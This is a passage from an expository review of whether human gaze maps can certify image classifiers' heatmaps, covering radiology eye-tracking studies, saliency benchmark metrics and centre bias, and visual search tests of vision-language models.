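The researchers compared the model's first four fixations with those of 50 people who viewed 147 new images freely. Like the people, the model tended to fixate on human figures, text and objects crucial to the scene, and its first fixation tended to be towards the centre. Versions trained to find the smallest object or to classify the scene matched people less well, and so did versions with much weaker or much stronger blur. A version rewarded for reducing the uncertainty in its description, without a sharp picture for comparison, matched people at least as well as the original. The original also reproduced the main preferences of 6,720 people in another dataset.

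The model matched people less closely on exact positions. Its heatmaps correlated 0.37 with people's, compared with 0.28 and 0.18 for the versions trained on other tasks and 0.63 for DeepGaze, a network trained on recorded fixations to predict gaze. The model also looked at people in the images less often than human viewers did, and looked at their bodies more than their faces. Murlidaran and colleagues suggest that people viewing freely may also be trying to identify people and read their feelings. They chose test images in which the most salient region was away from the crucial one, which put programs based on bottom-up saliency at a disadvantage.

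So a system rewarded only for understanding a scene can develop several well-known human viewing habits. This makes information-gathering a credible explanation of where people look in general, but it doesn't show that any particular fixation was useful. The model's reward records whether a fixation improved the description, while a human fixation map has no such record. Yarbus's phrase "may carry" also includes many fixations that turn up nothing.

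### Looking without using

Radiology has the best-documented cases of people looking at something and failing to use it. Harold Kundel and his colleagues studied radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be a sign of cancer. They classed 30% of misses as search errors, because the radiologist's gaze never came within three degrees of the nodule. In the other 70%, the radiologist looked at the nodule but didn't report it. Kundel's group called these recognition errors if the look was brief (25% of all misses) and decision errors if it was longer (45%).

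Radiologists reading CT scans slice by slice can also look at a nodule without reporting it. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the share of nodules that each radiologist in one study reported, among those their gaze had covered, ranged from 47 out of 100 to 103 out of 124.

People can also look straight at something much larger than a nodule and not notice it. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, into a lung CT scan. Of 24 radiologists searching the scan for nodules, 20 didn't notice the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and expertise offers little protection against it. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, pooled 14 studies and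 found it in 56% of experts and 62% of novices, a difference that could be due to chance. When Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a large gorilla in a fingerprint, professional analysts missed it more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen think this may be a by-product of skill, because the analysts had learned to filter out what doesn't matter.

People can also look at something as part of their reasoning without it being evidence for their conclusion. Carmody, Nodine and Kundel (1981), in *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning*, recorded four radiologists searching X-rays with artificial nodules. The radiologists often looked at a nodule, moved their gaze at least five degrees away and then looked back. They did this for 19% of the nodules they reported with high confidence, 55% with moderate confidence and 83% with low confidence,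 and for 86% of the nodules they fixated but didn't report. Carmody and colleagues infer that, for the unreported nodules, the radiologists had noticed a possible abnormality, compared it with normal structures such as rib ends and blood vessels, and decided against it.

On normal films, only 1.7% of eye movements were part of a similar return. The other figures are shares of nodules, not eye movements, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. But two other experiments also suggest the comparisons are useful. Carmody and colleagues flashed X-rays at three viewers who were already looking at the right spot. Exposures longer than 180 milliseconds gave no further help with nodules, and even at 480 milliseconds the viewers recognised only 53% of the least visible ones. In earlier work, radiologists who had to view films in six separate pieces found no more nodules than usual and raised 37% more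 false alarms.

A fixation map is an unreliable record of evidence because it adds up viewing time. A spot that the radiologist doubted, revisited and dismissed can be brighter than one that let them make the diagnosis at a glance. Rib ends are bright because the radiologist used them for comparison. If a radiologist glances at a pacemaker lead and disregards it, the map is bright there too, and that fixation increases the map's agreement with a classifier that relies on the lead.

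### Using without looking

People can attend to a place without moving their eyes to it, which is called covert attention. In V1 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, for example, masked textures drew attention to one side in displays too brief for the eyes to follow. An eye tracker doesn't register such shifts.

Peripheral vision is blurred but still informative. Murlidaran and Eckstein give the example of a viewer who can tell from the corner of an eye that something is a tool, but has to look at it to see that it is a screwdriver. They also say that looking within about two degrees of an object may be as good as looking at its centre, and that in some scenes one fixation between a hand and an object may be enough to see both. The fixation map would then peak at an empty spot. Judging heart size on an X-ray could be similar. It depends on how wide the heart is relative to the chest, and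 a radiologist may be able to see the outer edges of both while looking at the middle.

*Seeing with Humans* (Sugano and Bulling, 2016) provides indirect evidence that people recognise scenes partly from places they don't fixate. Sugano and Bulling showed image classifiers only the most-viewed parts of photographs. These parts were good for identifying the objects that people mention when they describe a picture, but the network needed to see more of the background to recognise the type of scene. People name scene types easily, so they presumably get some of that information from peripheral vision, though they may simply need less of it than the network does. The viewing data came from people moving a mouse to sharpen parts of a blurred picture, a substitute for eye tracking.

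The finer the evidence, the less people can use it without looking directly at it. In the CT study, 990 of 992 correctly reported nodules lay within 50 pixels of a point where the radiologist had looked. People apparently have to fixate small, faint targets to find them, though they can still miss targets they fixate. A fixation map is a less complete record of the evidence people used when that evidence is large or spread out, such as the size of a heart or the type of a scene.

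### Recording the evidence more directly

Gaze is an imperfect record of what people use, so some researchers ask people to show which parts of a picture matter. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017), in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, did this with an online game called Clicktionary. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph of an object. The other, the student, sees a blank square and has to name the object. The teacher drags the mouse across the picture, and the patches under the cursor appear on the student's screen. Each patch is 18 pixels wide in a 300-pixel image. The fewer patches the pair needs, the better its score. Averaging the patches over many pairs gives a map of the parts that matter for recognition. For a pair of glasses, the frame mattered more than the lenses.

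Several rules stop teachers from communicating in other ways. Patches appear at a rate the teacher can't control, each patch must touch the previous one, and uncovering continues until the student gets the answer or skips the picture. The maps were consistent across players. When Linsley and colleagues split the players at random into two groups, the groups' maps had rank correlations of 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 in the first, second and third experiments.

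Yet the maps barely correlated with saliency maps. The correlation was 0.00 with a program for bottom-up saliency, 0.03 with DeepGaze II (an earlier version of DeepGaze), and 0.14 with maps from people who had freely explored the pictures by mouse. Linsley and colleagues conclude that the parts people need for recognition differ from those that guide their eyes.

Their data support a narrower conclusion. None of the three comparisons used recorded eye movements or people who were trying to recognise the object. Because the task strongly affects where people look, fixations recorded during recognition might have matched the game's maps better. The game is also biased, because a teacher reveals what will help someone else, which may not be what the teacher relied on. Pairs that needed few patches produced noticeably different maps from pairs that needed many.

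Linsley and colleagues created a follow-up game, ClickMe, to collect enough maps to train neural networks. In ClickMe, a neural network takes the student's place, so people can play alone at any time. This makes large collections practical, but it also gives players a reason to reveal whatever the network recognises, which may not be what a person would need.

Murlidaran and Eckstein's removal procedure comes closer to measuring whether people use an object as evidence. They erased an object, collected new descriptions and asked other people how much the meaning had changed. An object scores highly only if people's descriptions depend on its presence, regardless of where they looked. The method is laborious, and it can underrate evidence that appears twice, because removing one copy leaves the other.

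These maps answer different questions, so an overseer has to choose the human map to suit the question about the model.

| Human map | What it records | Oversight question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations in free viewing | What people look at when they have no set task | Is the model relying on something a casual viewer would probably look at? |
| Fixations during the model's task | What a person inspected, including things they dismissed or missed | Did the expert inspect the region the model relied on? |
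| Patches revealed in a recognition game | Parts people choose so that a partner can name the object | Does the model rely on parts that would be enough for a person? |
| Effects of removing objects | What people's answers depend on | Does the model's answer depend on the same things? |

When a radiologist diagnoses an enlarged heart, a fixation map can show that they inspected the area around the pacemaker lead. To find out whether the lead affected the diagnosis, someone would have to edit the lead out of the X-ray and ask radiologists to read the image again.

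## How is agreement scored, and what do the scores reward?

The third step of the certifying argument is that a high agreement score means the human map and the model map highlight the same places. Whether this is true depends on the formula used to compute the score. Researchers use several, and two formulas can rank the same two model maps in opposite orders when comparing them with a human map. Most of the formulas come from gaze prediction research, where researchers compete to build programs that forecast where people will look. Researchers who study classifiers and vision-language models have borrowed them.

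### The benchmarks

Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues run the main competition, the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, which replaced an older MIT benchmark in 2019. Anyone can download its test images, but the organisers keep the fixations private so that nobody can fit a model to them.

| Dataset | Test pictures | Viewers per picture | Viewing time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MIT300 | 300 indoor and outdoor scenes | 39 | 3 seconds |
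| CAT2000 | 2,000 pictures in 20 categories, including cartoons and fractals | 24 | 5 seconds |
| COCO-Freeview | 1,000 everyday scenes | 10 | 5 seconds |

In all three, people looked at the pictures without being given a task, which is called free viewing. A radiologist does have a task, and tasks change where people look, so scores from free viewing may not apply to radiologists. The COCO-Freeview photographs come from COCO-Search18, an earlier dataset in which people searched for a particular kind of object, such as a clock or a car. Researchers can therefore compare where people look when searching and when viewing freely, using the same pictures.

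SALICON, which many gaze predictors use for training, records mouse movements instead of eye movements. Online workers moved a mouse over the pictures, and their mouse traces are an imperfect substitute for gaze. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) trained a gaze predictor on five eye-tracking datasets. The paper's appendix reports that this predictor did slightly worse on SALICON's traces than a map of where the traces fall on average. After the researchers adjusted a few general settings, such as the centre bias and the spread of the fixations, it did nearly as well as a model trained on SALICON.

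Eye-tracking datasets also differ from each other. When Kümmerer and colleagues trained a predictor on one dataset and tested it on another, its score fell by more than 40%. Training on four other datasets still left 58% of that gap. Adjusting fewer than 20 settings then closed about three quarters of what remained, and 50 pictures were nearly enough to choose those settings. Much of what a gaze score measures is specific to the laboratory and the choice of pictures. A score for a classifier's heatmap should be compared with a human ceiling measured on the same pictures and task.

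### The formulas

In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) tested eight scores on MIT300. Six of those scores, plus rank correlation, cover most comparisons between people and models.

AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a map has a higher value at a randomly chosen fixated pixel than at a random pixel elsewhere in the picture. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Only the order of the values matters, so a faint glow over the whole picture barely lowers the score as long as the fixated places are brighter. Shuffled AUC replaces the random pixels with places that people fixated in other pictures. Those places cluster near the middle, so a map doesn't score higher just for being bright there.

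Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how bright the map is at the *N* fixated points *x<sub>i</sub>*, in standard deviations above the map's mean:

$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

*P* is the model map, and μ<sub>P</sub> and σ<sub>P</sub> are its mean and standard deviation. The chance score is 0. Unlike AUC, NSS falls when a map is bright in places where nobody looked, because the extra brightness raises the mean.

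Linear correlation (CC) compares the model map with the blurred fixation map *H*, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{CC}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(P,H)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_H}$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient between a model's saliency map and a human gaze map runs from −1 to 1, and it penalizes missed places and falsely highlighted places equally. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) behaves almost the same way, and Bylinskii and colleagues recommend reporting one of the two when the maps are not probabilities.

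Rank correlation replaces each pixel's value with its rank, from darkest to brightest, and then correlates the ranks. Most of a typical fixation map is dark, so most of the ranking concerns places where few or no people looked. The size of the differences between pixels doesn't affect the score, so a nearly uniform map can get a high rank correlation if its tiny variations run in the right order.

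KL divergence and information gain treat a map as a probability distribution, with values that add up to 1. KL divergence measures how badly the model map approximates the fixation map, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_j H_j\log\frac{H_j}{P_j}$$

Information gain (IG) compares the model map with a baseline *B*, usually a centre map:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 P(x_i)-\log_2 B(x_i)\right]$$

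Gain is measured in bits per fixation. A gain of one bit means the map gives the fixated places, on geometric average, twice the probability that the centre map gives them. A gain of zero means the map predicts gaze no better than the centre map. Ratios between gains are meaningful, so a researcher can say that one model halves the gap that another leaves.

Both formulas are very sensitive to misses, because the logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number. Bylinskii and colleagues took the human fixation maps for MIT300 and set a random quarter of the brighter pixels to zero. The linear correlation with the original maps fell only from 1 to 0.85, but information gain fell from 2.50 bits to −1.78, below the −1.24 of a uniform map.

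Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017) showed in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* that no single map can win on every score, even if its maker knows the true probability of a fixation at every pixel. The map of those probabilities scores best on NSS and information gain. A blurred version of it, with the same blur as the human map, scores best on CC and KL divergence. The probability map divided by the centre bias scores best on shuffled AUC. In a simulation with 1,000 sets of 100 fixations, the map designed for each score won on that score.

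Entrants to the Tübingen benchmark can now submit fixation probabilities instead of a finished map, and the organisers use them to derive the best map for each score. This works for models that predict gaze, but a Grad-CAM heatmap isn't a forecast of fixations, and Grad-CAM has no rule for converting its values into probabilities. Any information gain or KL divergence for such a heatmap therefore depends partly on how the researcher converts it.

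### A worked example

Lay a 3-by-3 grid over a chest X-ray. A map gives 5 to the centre cell and 1 to each of the others. Its mean is 1.44 and its standard deviation is 1.26, so the centre is 2.83 standard deviations above the mean and every other cell is 0.35 below it. If six of ten fixations hit the centre,

$$\mathrm{NSS}=0.6\times 2.83-0.4\times 0.35=1.56$$

The map scores well above chance, although it would be the same for any image and so contains no information about this X-ray.

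Suppose the other four fixations all landed on a nodule in one corner cell. On other X-rays, people also put 60% of their fixations in the centre, but spread the rest evenly over the other eight cells. The table compares the centre map with two others. One gives the 5 to the nodule's cell instead, and the other gives 5 to both the centre and the nodule's cell. The baseline for information gain is the average distribution of fixations on the other X-rays.

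| Map | NSS | CC | AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bright centre | 1.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.14 |
| Bright nodule | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −0.60 |
| Both bright | 1.87 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The uninformative centre map scores higher than the map that marks the nodule on NSS, CC and AUC, but lower on shuffled AUC. Information gain is positive only for the map that combines the centre bias and the nodule. This metric measures improvement over a baseline that already includes the centre bias, so the centre map gains nothing. The nodule map does worse than the baseline because it loses more in the centre than it gains in the corner.

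Detecting nodules doesn't require a classifier's heatmap to be bright at the centre. On this X-ray, four of the five scores would rank the classifier's heatmap below a centre-bright map drawn without looking at the image.

### Centre bias in real data

People look near the middle of a picture partly because photographers put their subjects there. Viewers in a laboratory also favour the middle of the screen, and Müller and colleagues note that people do so even when the relevant content is at the edge. The effect on scores is large. Bylinskii and colleagues scored several simple maps against the MIT300 fixations:

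| Map | AUC | Shuffled AUC | NSS | CC | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unlimited viewers (estimated) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 3.29 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| One viewer | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 0.53 | −8.49 |
| Centre map | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Fixation map from another picture | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.20 | −6.90 |
| Uniform map | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.24 |

Measured by AUC, a smooth map that peaks in the middle of the picture predicts people's gaze almost as well as one real person's fixations do. That person's fixations score very poorly on information gain, but only because one viewer makes so few of them that the resulting map is close to zero in most of the places where other people looked.

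On CAT2000 the centre map does even better. In the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *results CAT2000*, it has a higher AUC than 21 of the 29 listed models. Its NSS of 2.09 is higher than that of every model except DeepGaze IIE, a later version of the DeepGaze gaze predictor, which scores 2.11. Many of the models it beats are old and don't model the centre bias, so the ranking reflects that omission as much as how well they process the picture. On COCO-Freeview, the same benchmark's *results COCO Freeview* give the centre map an AUC of 0.80 but a shuffled AUC of 0.50, which is chance level.

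Shuffled AUC is an incomplete correction for centre bias, because the evidence is sometimes in the middle of the image. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that if people mostly fixate the centre of a particular picture, even a correct prediction scores near chance. The heart, for example, lies near the middle of a chest X-ray. A classifier that measured it properly could get a poor shuffled AUC, while a map with a fixed central blob would get a good ordinary AUC. Neither score can distinguish a habit of looking at the centre from a judgement about the heart when both produce fixations in the same place.

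The problem is probably worse for medical images than for photographs. Technicians position patients the same way each time, so the average fixation map over other X-rays would show roughly where hearts and lungs are, rather than just a central blob.

### The human ceiling

People don't all look at the same places, so a model can't match every viewer perfectly. Researchers therefore report a model's score as a percentage of the human ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other. The percentage depends heavily on which people they compare.

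The centre map uses no information about the picture. On MIT300, its NSS is still 56% of the score for one viewer and 28% of the estimate for unlimited viewers. With chance subtracted, its AUC is 93% of the score for one viewer.

Reporting agreement as a percentage of the human ceiling can also make a weak relationship look strong. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reports that one captioning model's attention reached 89% of that ceiling. The model's average rank correlation with a person was 0.243, and the ceiling, the average correlation between two people, was 0.272. A correlation of 0.243 means that the model's map accounts for only about 6% (0.243²) of the variation in the ranks of one person's map.

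The low ceiling comes from noise in the individual maps. Suppose each person's map is the sum of a part that everyone shares and an independent personal part. If the shared part makes up a proportion *s* of the variation, then

$$r_{\text{person, person}}=s,\qquad r_{\text{shared part, person}}=\sqrt{s}$$

With *s* = 0.272, a map that captured the shared part perfectly would correlate at 0.52 with each person, which is 192% of the reported ceiling. The model's 0.243 is 47% of 0.52. The assumptions are simple and the formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it explains why a person-to-person ceiling is low, because a model map can be free of the personal noise that separates two viewers.

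Gaze predictors have already cleared a similar bar. The usual ceiling on the Tübingen benchmark predicts each viewer from all the others. In 2025 the model that Kümmerer and colleagues built had the best results on all three datasets. The appendix to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* gives its information gain and the corresponding ceiling:

| Dataset | Model (bits) | Other viewers (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
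| MIT300 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| CAT2000 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| COCO-Freeview | 1.07 | 0.87 |

A model can score above the ceiling and still have room to improve. COCO-Freeview has ten viewers per picture, so the ceiling is calculated by predicting each viewer's fixations from those of only nine others, which leave many gaps. The model has learned from thousands of pictures and can fill some of these gaps. Kümmerer and colleagues also give an upper bound, which includes the fixations of the viewer being predicted. On COCO-Freeview's validation pictures, this bound is 1.51 bits and the model scores 1.03. The best possible score lies somewhere between the ceiling and the upper bound.

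Centre bias raises people's agreement with each other, but it can raise a model's agreement with people more. In the comparison by Christian and colleagues, people either named what someone in the picture was paying attention to or described the whole scene. The captioning model reached 89% of the ceiling in both tasks. A centre map alone reached 74% in the first task and 94% in the second. When the researchers removed the influence of the centre map from both the model's score and the ceiling, the model's result fell to 68% in the first task and 54% in the second. The model still matched people better than chance, so it carried some information about the particular picture.

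### Choices that change the score

Blurring a model's map usually raises its agreement with gaze, because the human map is already blurred and blur turns a near miss into a partial overlap. Christian and colleagues tried eleven blur widths on the maps from each of their four captioning models. The best width raised the scores by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the ceiling, though the models' order stayed the same. A study that blurs one method's maps but not another's could easily produce a difference of that size.

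The blur applied to human fixation maps also affects some scores. In July 2023 the organisers of the *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark* found that their CAT2000 fixation maps used a different blur width from the one supplied with the dataset. Correcting it changed the CC and KL scores, and the organisers had to score every model again.

Resolution causes a similar problem. A heatmap with few cells has to be enlarged to the size of the picture, and according to the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, the method of enlargement can affect the scores, especially KL divergence. Enlargement also increases the number of values without adding information. The captioning models' attention forms a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, it has 65,536 values, all derived from the 196 that the model computed. A significance test that treated every pixel as a separate observation would find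 almost any correlation significant. Christian and colleagues avoid this by testing differences across images and people.

Averaging over viewers raises the correlation because it cancels personal noise. Christian and colleagues compared the model with each person separately and then averaged the results. Under the same assumptions as before, the correlation with the average map of *n* people is

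$$r_n=r_1\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)s}}$$

where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the average correlation with one person. With the 27 people who did the first task, 0.243 would become about 0.44. The model would be no more human-like. Two studies that report 0.24 and 0.44 could therefore have found the same degree of agreement.

Transformers add another choice because they have many attention heads, parallel units that each compute their own attention weights. Two of the captioning models had 32 heads that could supply a map, and Molmo, a larger vision-language model in the same comparison, had 784. Picking the head that best matches people and reporting its score on the same pictures inflates the score through chance. The highest of 32 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean.

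Christian and colleagues chose the head on 160 pictures and scored it on the other 40, in five rotations, so that a lucky match wouldn't inflate the score. In their data, luck would have added at most 0.003 to the correlation, so the selected heads did match people better than the others. But the procedure can't show that the model's output depends on the chosen head. In a model with 784 heads, hundreds may not follow human gaze, and the best head's score describes only a small part of the model.

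### The baselines a score needs

A bare agreement score is hard to interpret, so a comparison should include at least four reference scores from the same pictures, with the same formula and processing:

- A centre map, made by averaging people's fixations on all the other pictures. A plain round bump is a weaker control. The appendix to *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* shows that it misses much of the structure in real viewing habits.
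- Shuffled fixations, meaning a human map from a randomly chosen other picture. Such a map has realistic peaks and a realistic spread, but in places that have nothing to do with the picture under test. If a model map matches the wrong person's map almost as well as the right one, the agreement isn't about the content.
- A simple saliency program, such as the one by Itti and Koch. A classifier whose heatmap agrees with gaze no better than this may only be picking up the same bright edges.
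- A second human, or preferably both one other person and the average of a group, since the two give very different ceilings.

Christian and colleagues also tested GBVS, a simple, widely used program that marks places unlike the rest of the picture. It reached 92% of the human ceiling when people described scenes, ahead of every captioning model the team had trained. But its maps had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the centre map, and removing the centre bias cut its score to 21%. The Itti and Koch program scored 42% before the centre bias was removed and 41% after.

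The task may require another baseline. When people had to say what someone in a picture was paying attention to, a map that marked every person in it reached 98% of the ceiling. For the chest X-ray, the equivalent would be an outline of the heart and lungs. If that outline matches the radiologist's gaze as well as the classifier's heatmap does, the heatmap's score shows only that it covers the right organs.

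## Do models show the pop-out effects that the V1 account predicts?

A model can closely match where people look in photographs but select those places for different reasons. A face often has strong contrast, lies near the middle of the photograph and helps viewers understand the scene. A model that responds to any one of these features will highlight the face, and its agreement score won't show which feature it used.

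Simple artificial displays separate these influences. In a grid of bars that are identical except for one tilted bar at a random position, no bar means more than another, and a centre bias doesn't help. The tilted bar stands out only because it differs from its neighbours. People find it almost at once however many bars there are, an effect called pop-out. The V1 hypothesis attributes pop-out to suppression between cells with similar tuning. A model that misses the tilted bar must be choosing places in some other way. Finding the bar is weaker evidence that a model works as the V1 hypothesis describes, because the older Itti and Koch program also marks places that differ from their surroundings.

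### What gaze predictors have learned

Most modern gaze predictors reuse networks that already recognise objects. *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026) describes DeepGaze IIE as passing the picture through several such networks with fixed weights. A small added network, trained on recorded fixations, combines their internal responses with a centre bias to predict the probability of a fixation at each point.

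Hayes and Henderson (2021), in *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features*, examined what three predictors respond to. In their data, 100 people viewed 100 scenes to memorise them or judge their beauty. Hayes and Henderson related each predictor's value at each fixated place to several properties of the scene, including how meaningful human raters found the region and how salient it was in an Itti and Koch map. The table gives the strength of each association on a common scale.

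| Predictor | Meaning | Low-level saliency | Nearness to centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepGaze II | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| MSI-Net | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| SAM-ResNet | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Symmetry and line junctions hardly mattered. In more meaningful regions, DeepGaze II's values depended less on low-level saliency, while the other two predictors' values depended on it more. All three therefore respond to something correlated with contrast in photographs, but this doesn't show that they would mark an odd bar in a grid.

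Other studies identify the content that predictors favour. Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2023), in *What Do Deep Saliency Models Learn about Visual Attention?*, found that faces, text, animals, vehicles and actions such as snowboarding raised one predictor's values, while sky, pavement and carpet lowered them. The sizes of these effects depended on the training pictures. In *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) trained an object-recognition network to predict gaze. Its most head-selective units became far more selective, with their average NSS on people's heads rising from 1.21 to as much as 3.38. For text, the average rose only from 1.10 to 1.38. He, Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to respond to faces whether or not they were salient in a given picture.

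### Odd items in arrays and photographs

He and colleagues also ran five gaze predictors on 80 pop-out arrays. They measured how bright each map was on the odd item, in standard deviations above the map's mean. Two older programs based on contrast, BMS and GBVS, scored 3.65 and 2.57. Three deep networks, DeepGaze II, SAM and DVA, scored 1.66, 1.25 and 1.19, although such networks beat the older programs on photographs. The odd item was still well above average brightness in the deep networks' maps, so He and colleagues overstate the result when they say these networks "completely fail". The study had no recorded fixations for these arrays and assumed that people would look at the odd item.

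The pop-out signal seems to get lost in the network's later layers. In the object-recognition network that He and colleagues studied, the ten units that best marked the odd item averaged 2.12 in a middle layer but only 0.38 in the last convolutional layer. Training on gaze never raised the last-layer average above 0.98. The earlier study *Deep saliency* (2018) found that a similar network trained on gaze developed units that compare a spot with its surroundings. Having such units is evidently not enough for pop-out if the network's output doesn't use them.

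In *Do Saliency Models Detect Odd-One-Out Targets?*, Kotseruba, Wloka and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test on 20 saliency models, eight of them deep networks. They made 2,514 arrays of 49 items in which one item differed in colour, orientation or size. They turned each model's saliency map into a series of simulated fixations by selecting the brightest point, blanking out a small circle around it and moving to the next brightest. With 100 fixations, about twice the number of items, three older models found more than 90% of the targets and DeepGaze II came close. With 25 fixations, most models missed over half the targets. When the researchers applied the same procedure to maps of human fixations on 51 somewhat different patterns, it found 98% of the targets, after an average of 13 fixations.

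The difficulty extends to photographs. Kotseruba and colleagues collected 2,001 photographs of similar objects with one odd one out, such as a single red sweet among green ones. On average, the three best older programs rated the odd object more salient than the others in 55% of the pictures, and the three best deep networks did so in 45%. Both groups did much worse when the odd object didn't differ in colour.

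Adding odd-one-out images to the training data helped little. One network's detection rate on the arrays stayed at about 46%, and another's, originally 68%, ranged from 64% to 72% depending on the training mixture. Ordinary gaze datasets barely test odd-one-out detection. Kotseruba and colleagues counted only 33 odd-one-out pictures among SALICON's 20,000 and three among the 1,003 in MIT1003, another common dataset, so a predictor could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average score.

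Gaze prediction has advanced since these programs were written. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer, 2026) trained a vision-language model to write out the coordinates of each successive fixation. On MIT1003, it gained 2.18 bits per fixation over a centre map, while the older DeepGaze III gained 1.49, even with a stronger image encoder. Across nine models from four families, success at predicting gaze had a rank correlation of 0.93 with scores on MMMU, a general test of reasoning about images.

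Better gaze prediction is therefore associated with better general understanding of pictures. This fits the view that people look at what helps them make sense of a scene, but it doesn't show whether the new model handles pop-out. Its five test datasets are mostly photographs. About 4% of the images in one of them, CAT2000, are synthetic patterns, which is too few to noticeably affect an average score.

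### Visual search by vision-language models

Researchers can also show a vision-language model a search display and ask which feature makes the odd item different. Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, using images that Kotseruba and colleagues had collected. GPT-4o scored 89.2 out of 100 on the arrays and 47.6 on the photographs. The photographs were harder partly because the model had to choose from seven features, several of which could be correct, while the arrays had only three. The question tests whether a model can name the difference, so it doesn't show where the model's saliency map would peak.

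A more specific prediction is that adding distractors should not make a target that pops out harder to find. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models which quarter of a picture held the target. GPT-4o found a clearly larger circle 83% of the time, regardless of how many other circles there were (up to 49), and a digit of a unique colour 85% of the time, also regardless of number. When it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, its accuracy fell as digits were added. Ninety people who briefly saw the displays showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.2 90B were less human-like.

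Newer models often get such displays right, which leaves few errors to analyse. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, therefore counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes before answering, as a rough stand-in for reaction time. Adding more letters did not increase the number of tokens GPT-5.5 used to find a red T among black Ts, but each added letter took about five more tokens when the red T was among red Ls and black Ts.

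The resemblance does not hold when the target is missing. In an older public dataset that Wick used for comparison, people searched different displays, also for a combination of features. They took about 26 milliseconds per item to establish that the target was absent and 9 milliseconds per item to find it when it was present. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, using 2.9 tokens per letter when the target was absent and 5.0 when it was present. Token counts also depend on when a model uses reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote almost no reasoning tokens in most of these searches and still usually answered correctly.

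Search asymmetries are a stricter test because both searches use the same items. People easily find a tilted bar among vertical ones but struggle to find a vertical bar among tilted ones. Both models had the most difficulty confirming that a set of vertical bars contained no tilted one. Claude Opus 4.8 got 51 of 100 such displays right, compared with 96 of 100 when it had to confirm that a set of tilted bars contained no vertical one. GPT-5.5 made no errors, but used a median of 241 tokens on the first task and 69 on the second. Wick notes that the two questions used different words, "tilted" and "vertical", which may explain part of the difference.

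### A comparison with 1,250 people

*Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. It tested 1,250 people recruited online and three small Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B) on the same pictures. The people and models had to say whether a picture contained a plain yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes with shadows and overlaps, a plain yellow cube.

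Displays had 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 items, and half contained the target. Combining these conditions with nine sets of distractors, two- and three-dimensional versions, and 25 random layouts produced 6,300 pictures. Each person completed 126 trials. Each model responded to every picture ten times, with between one and ten full stops added to the instructions to vary its responses. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

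The table groups the nine sets by what distinguishes the target, using the names of the flat shapes.

| Distractors around the yellow square | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circles, blue squares or both | Search time nearly constant | Errors below 5% at every display size |
| Yellow circles, alone or with blue circles | Slower with more items | Accurate, with more errors in large 3D displays |
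| Textured yellow squares | Moderately hard | At 256 items, missed about half the targets but almost never reported one that wasn't there |
| Yellow circles and blue squares | Moderately hard | At 256 items, at most 9% errors with the target present and over 50% with it absent |
| Yellow circles, blue squares and blue circles | Easier than the previous set | Harder than the previous set, with a tendency to answer "present" |
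| Yellow circles, blue squares and textured yellow squares | Hardest | In large 3D displays, missed up to 79% of targets but were almost always right when there was none |

The models and people generally found the same searches hard. Across the 18 combinations of distractors and dimension, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with their response times. But these correlations are based on the difficulty of whole displays, not on places within a picture. Zhang and colleagues attribute the match to properties of the displays, such as how similar the items are, which could make a search hard for almost any system.

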